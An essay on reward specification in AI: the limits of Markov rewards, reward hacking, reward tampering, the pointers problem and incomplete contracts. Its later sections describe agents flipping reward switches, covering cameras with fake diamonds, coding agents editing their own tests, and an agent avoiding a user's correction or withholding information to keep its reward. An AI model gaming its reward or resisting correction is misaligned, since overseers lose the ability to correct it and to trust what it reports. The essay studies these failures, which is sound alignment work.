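The two acceptable rules have a combined reward of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable rule earns 10, the unacceptable rules must average 10 as well. So no choice of numbers can give both acceptable rules a higher reward than both unacceptable ones.

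*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. Under a Markov reward, each situation has a list of best actions, and a robot that always picks from these lists does as well as possible. If locking and leaving open are both on the list at each door, the robot can lock any combination of doors and still do as well as possible. Similarly, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because if that policy is best, always playing rock is just as good.

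The owner could avoid the problem by choosing one acceptable rule and rewarding only that. She would lose nothing unless the robot later needed the other rule, for example because the front lock broke. So a reward that misrepresents a goal can still lead to behaviour that satisfies it.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare, at least in small worlds. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in batches of 200, mostly for worlds with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward. They also give an efficient method for finding a reward when one exists. However, even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where her machine will work may be unable to write its reward.

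### What a goal must be like to have a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a reward can represent. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of everything a machine observes and does, and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms of expected utility and a fifth, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step of experience, and let A and B be two ways in which things might continue after it. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom requires that

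u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures or remove it, but cannot reverse it. The owner of the building breaks this axiom. After the robot locks the front door, she wants it to leave the back door open, and after it leaves the front door open, she wants it to lock the back.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the fifth axiom is unnecessary. The designer can set each step's reward to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The caretaker robot would need to remember only what it did at the last door. But Bowling and colleagues point out that, in general, such a reward requires a complete memory of the past, and a machine with limited resources may be unable to compute it. If ten things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories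 of twenty steps. Rewards that depend on history remove the limit on what a designer can express, but they help in practice only if she knows which parts of the past matter.

Memory does not help with goals that break the other four axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants as much profit as possible, provided that its average safety score is at least 0. Fast driving brings a profit of 3 and a safety score of −1, steady driving brings 2 and 0, and slow driving brings 0 and 1. The company prefers steady driving to fast driving because fast driving breaks its safety rule. But it prefers an even mix of fast and slow driving, with an average profit of 1.5 and a safety score of 0, to an even mix of steady and slow driving, which has a profit of only 1. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals violate the independence axiom, so no single reward can represent them, whatever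 the machine remembers. A defender of the axioms could tell the company to put a price on safety instead, but that would be a different goal.

Several rewards together can sometimes express a goal that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that, apart from degenerate cases, they can pick out any set of acceptable policies that involve no randomness. The owner of the building could count locked and open doors separately and ask for at least one of each, but the robot would then no longer have a single quantity to maximise. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals with incomparable options, such as the careers in law and music.

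### Why a nearly correct reward may not be enough

A designer who can't write exactly the right reward might settle for one that leaves out some details but never points the machine in the wrong direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a reward exists. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π by the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected total by the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

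J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A machine that switches from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

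But even the better proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole house | 3 | 2 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the whole house with probability 1/6, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the occasional full clean above the clean kitchen, and the true reward reverses that order, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them values all policies equally.

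The table illustrates their argument for robots that can choose a whole course of action at random. By the true reward, cleaning only the kitchen is worth as much as a 1/3 chance of cleaning the whole house. By the proxy, it is worth no more than a zero chance. A policy that cleans the whole house with any probability between 0 and 1/3 therefore ranks above cleaning only the kitchen by the proxy, but below it by the true reward. Two rewards can avoid this conflict only if they agree on the equivalent probability for every policy, and then they rank all policies identically.

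The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy does exist if she considers only a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem by adding the condition that the policies must differ along more than one dimension. The paper also proves a similar impossibility for machines that plan with an imperfect model of the world, and finds no such guarantee for finite lists in that case.

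However, a hackable proxy may do no harm. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen. It is hackable because a 95% chance of a clean attic scores higher than the certainty of a clean kitchen. But a robot that maximises it will clean all three rooms, which is also best by the true reward. The definition of hackability ignores how much true reward is at stake and how likely training is to find the policies on which the proxy and the true reward disagree. Skalse and colleagues remark, for example, that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, even though a proxy for clean dishes would undervalue doing so.

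Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition clearly too restrictive. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments support this objection. Flawed proxies were often safe to maximise in them, although the theorem makes any proxy hackable if it ranks policies differently from the true reward. The theorem shows that a designer can't guarantee safety by inspecting an imperfect reward alone. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

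### Interfering with the reward

Even a perfect reward function has to run on a computer and get its information from sensors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses agents that could interfere with either. In its main example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out. Its reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. But the agent can reach two switches, one for diamonds and one for rocks, that set whether each object counts as +1 or −1. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both to +1 and push everything in. With one diamond and two rocks, it observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is −1.

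One remedy is to make the agent judge every future by its current reward function. If that function counts rocks as −1, the agent gains nothing by flipping the switch for rocks. But suppose the function wrongly rewards rocks at the start, and a user will correct it if the agent passes her. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour will avoid her and keep gathering rocks. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that plans as if its current function would control all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so in their example it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Protecting a reward function from tampering can therefore protect its mistakes too, unless the designer carefully chooses how the agent plans.

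The agent can also interfere with the reward function's input. In another version of the example, it can stick pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera. It sees four squares at a time, so it can fill its view with false diamonds and then look towards the goal area. Everitt and colleagues discuss computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, instead of from the camera image. An agent that has just put up the pictures knows they are pictures, so they don't raise its reward. The designer then needs a function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, because otherwise the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets.

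Two agents could agree about what the pictures do and still act differently. One that values the camera image will choose four pictures over one real diamond in the goal area, while one that values diamonds in the goal area will choose the real diamond, because it predicts that the pictures won't move any diamonds. Neither is mistaken about how to achieve its goal. If the designer wanted diamonds, her mistake was to give the first agent a goal about a signal of the outcome instead of the outcome itself.

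Everitt and colleagues study incentives in simplified models and assume that the agent maximises reward. Turner thinks training need not produce such an agent. Present systems can still interfere with a check, whatever their motives, as coding agents do when they edit their own tests. Everitt and colleagues add that preventing tampering leaves open the problem of specifying a good reward.

### Values that refer to a person's picture of the world

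An agent that values diamonds has to know what counts as a diamond. It is harder to know what counts as most of the things people care about. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth observes that people value things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, friends and other people's happiness. Statisticians call these latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly.

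People want these things to be real. Someone who cares about a friend who disappeared ten years ago wants him to be happy, not just to believe that he is, even though she may never find out. But "happy" and "friend" are concepts in her model of the world, and some such concepts refer to nothing. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to actually be happy, but if there are no ghosts, a machine cannot make them happy.

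A machine that uses a person's model of the world will share that model's errors and may predict badly. If it uses a better model, some of the things the person values may not correspond to anything in it. So even a correct utility function is an incomplete instruction until someone settles what its inputs refer to.

An AI that asks a person what he wants can still get his goal wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world as highly as a similar one without it. He ranks worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, usually in news reports. The AI may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news. If it asks him to rank its possible actions instead, he has to predict their effects himself, which he often can't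 do. His behaviour also reveals little about how much he cares about strangers his choices won't affect.

The problem is less severe for concepts that correspond to a real pattern. As Wentworth notes, a machine with a very different model could still learn the concept of a tree, because examining one tree helps to predict others. Happiness and fairness are harder because several patterns might fit each word, and people disagree about which one they mean.

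A commenter on the post argues that designers shouldn't impose one general method of translating between models, because how to translate depends on the person's preferences. Someone who leaves food for her ancestors' ghosts and then stops believing in ghosts might give up the practice, or continue it to honour her ancestors. The commenter would have the AI learn how people think they ought to revise their concepts in such cases, and use the beliefs they would endorse on reflection. This seems sensible, but it makes the specification longer, because the designer must now describe the person's values, the beliefs she would endorse and how she would want to change both.

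### How unfinished contracts work

People delegate important work every day without specifying it exactly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. In economic theory, a complete contract states what the agent will receive for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts are almost never complete. The paper gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but the parties would not expect delivery if a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas arrived rotten.

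Contracts and rewards are incomplete for many of the same reasons. The people who write them can't think of every circumstance, and covering those they do think of takes time and money. Some things they care about are too hard to describe or verify. They may also leave a gap on purpose, preferring to decide later, when they expect to know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so the useful question is how to design well despite them.

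*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models. A complete contract would have to define the right reward for every answer to every prompt. If a model writes answers of 100 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers. Nobody could list them all, but a designer can cover many with one general rule, as the parties to a contract do.

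The pea contract works because courts and custom supply the missing terms. A judge will read the contract as requiring edible peas, and an experienced seller knows this without going to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that could use the surrounding law and culture to fill in incomplete instructions, as people do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that an assistant follow the standards of its role would serve a similar purpose. Language models already learn much about such standards from their training text.

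A machine may know the missing terms and still not follow them. If its written reward counts only weight, it may deliver rotten peas even though it understands that its owner wanted edible ones. To follow the implied terms, it must treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner wants, as Russell proposes, or have some other reason to comply. A human seller has such reasons because she may lose a lawsuit or her customers, and she probably also has some sense of fair dealing.

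People could also fill gaps in a goal as they arise. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and call for a human, which is some evidence that this can work. But a human reviewer can't answer every question from a fast system used by millions of people. If developers use another AI model as the judge, its verdicts become a new proxy.

A court usually awards damages after something has gone wrong, which works for rotten peas but not for harm that nobody can undo. Courts also depend on evidence that the parties may try to hide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a robot that expects people to rewrite its reward may withhold information to keep the reward it has. An institution that fills gaps for AI systems would therefore need to act before serious harm occurs, using information that the systems could not control.
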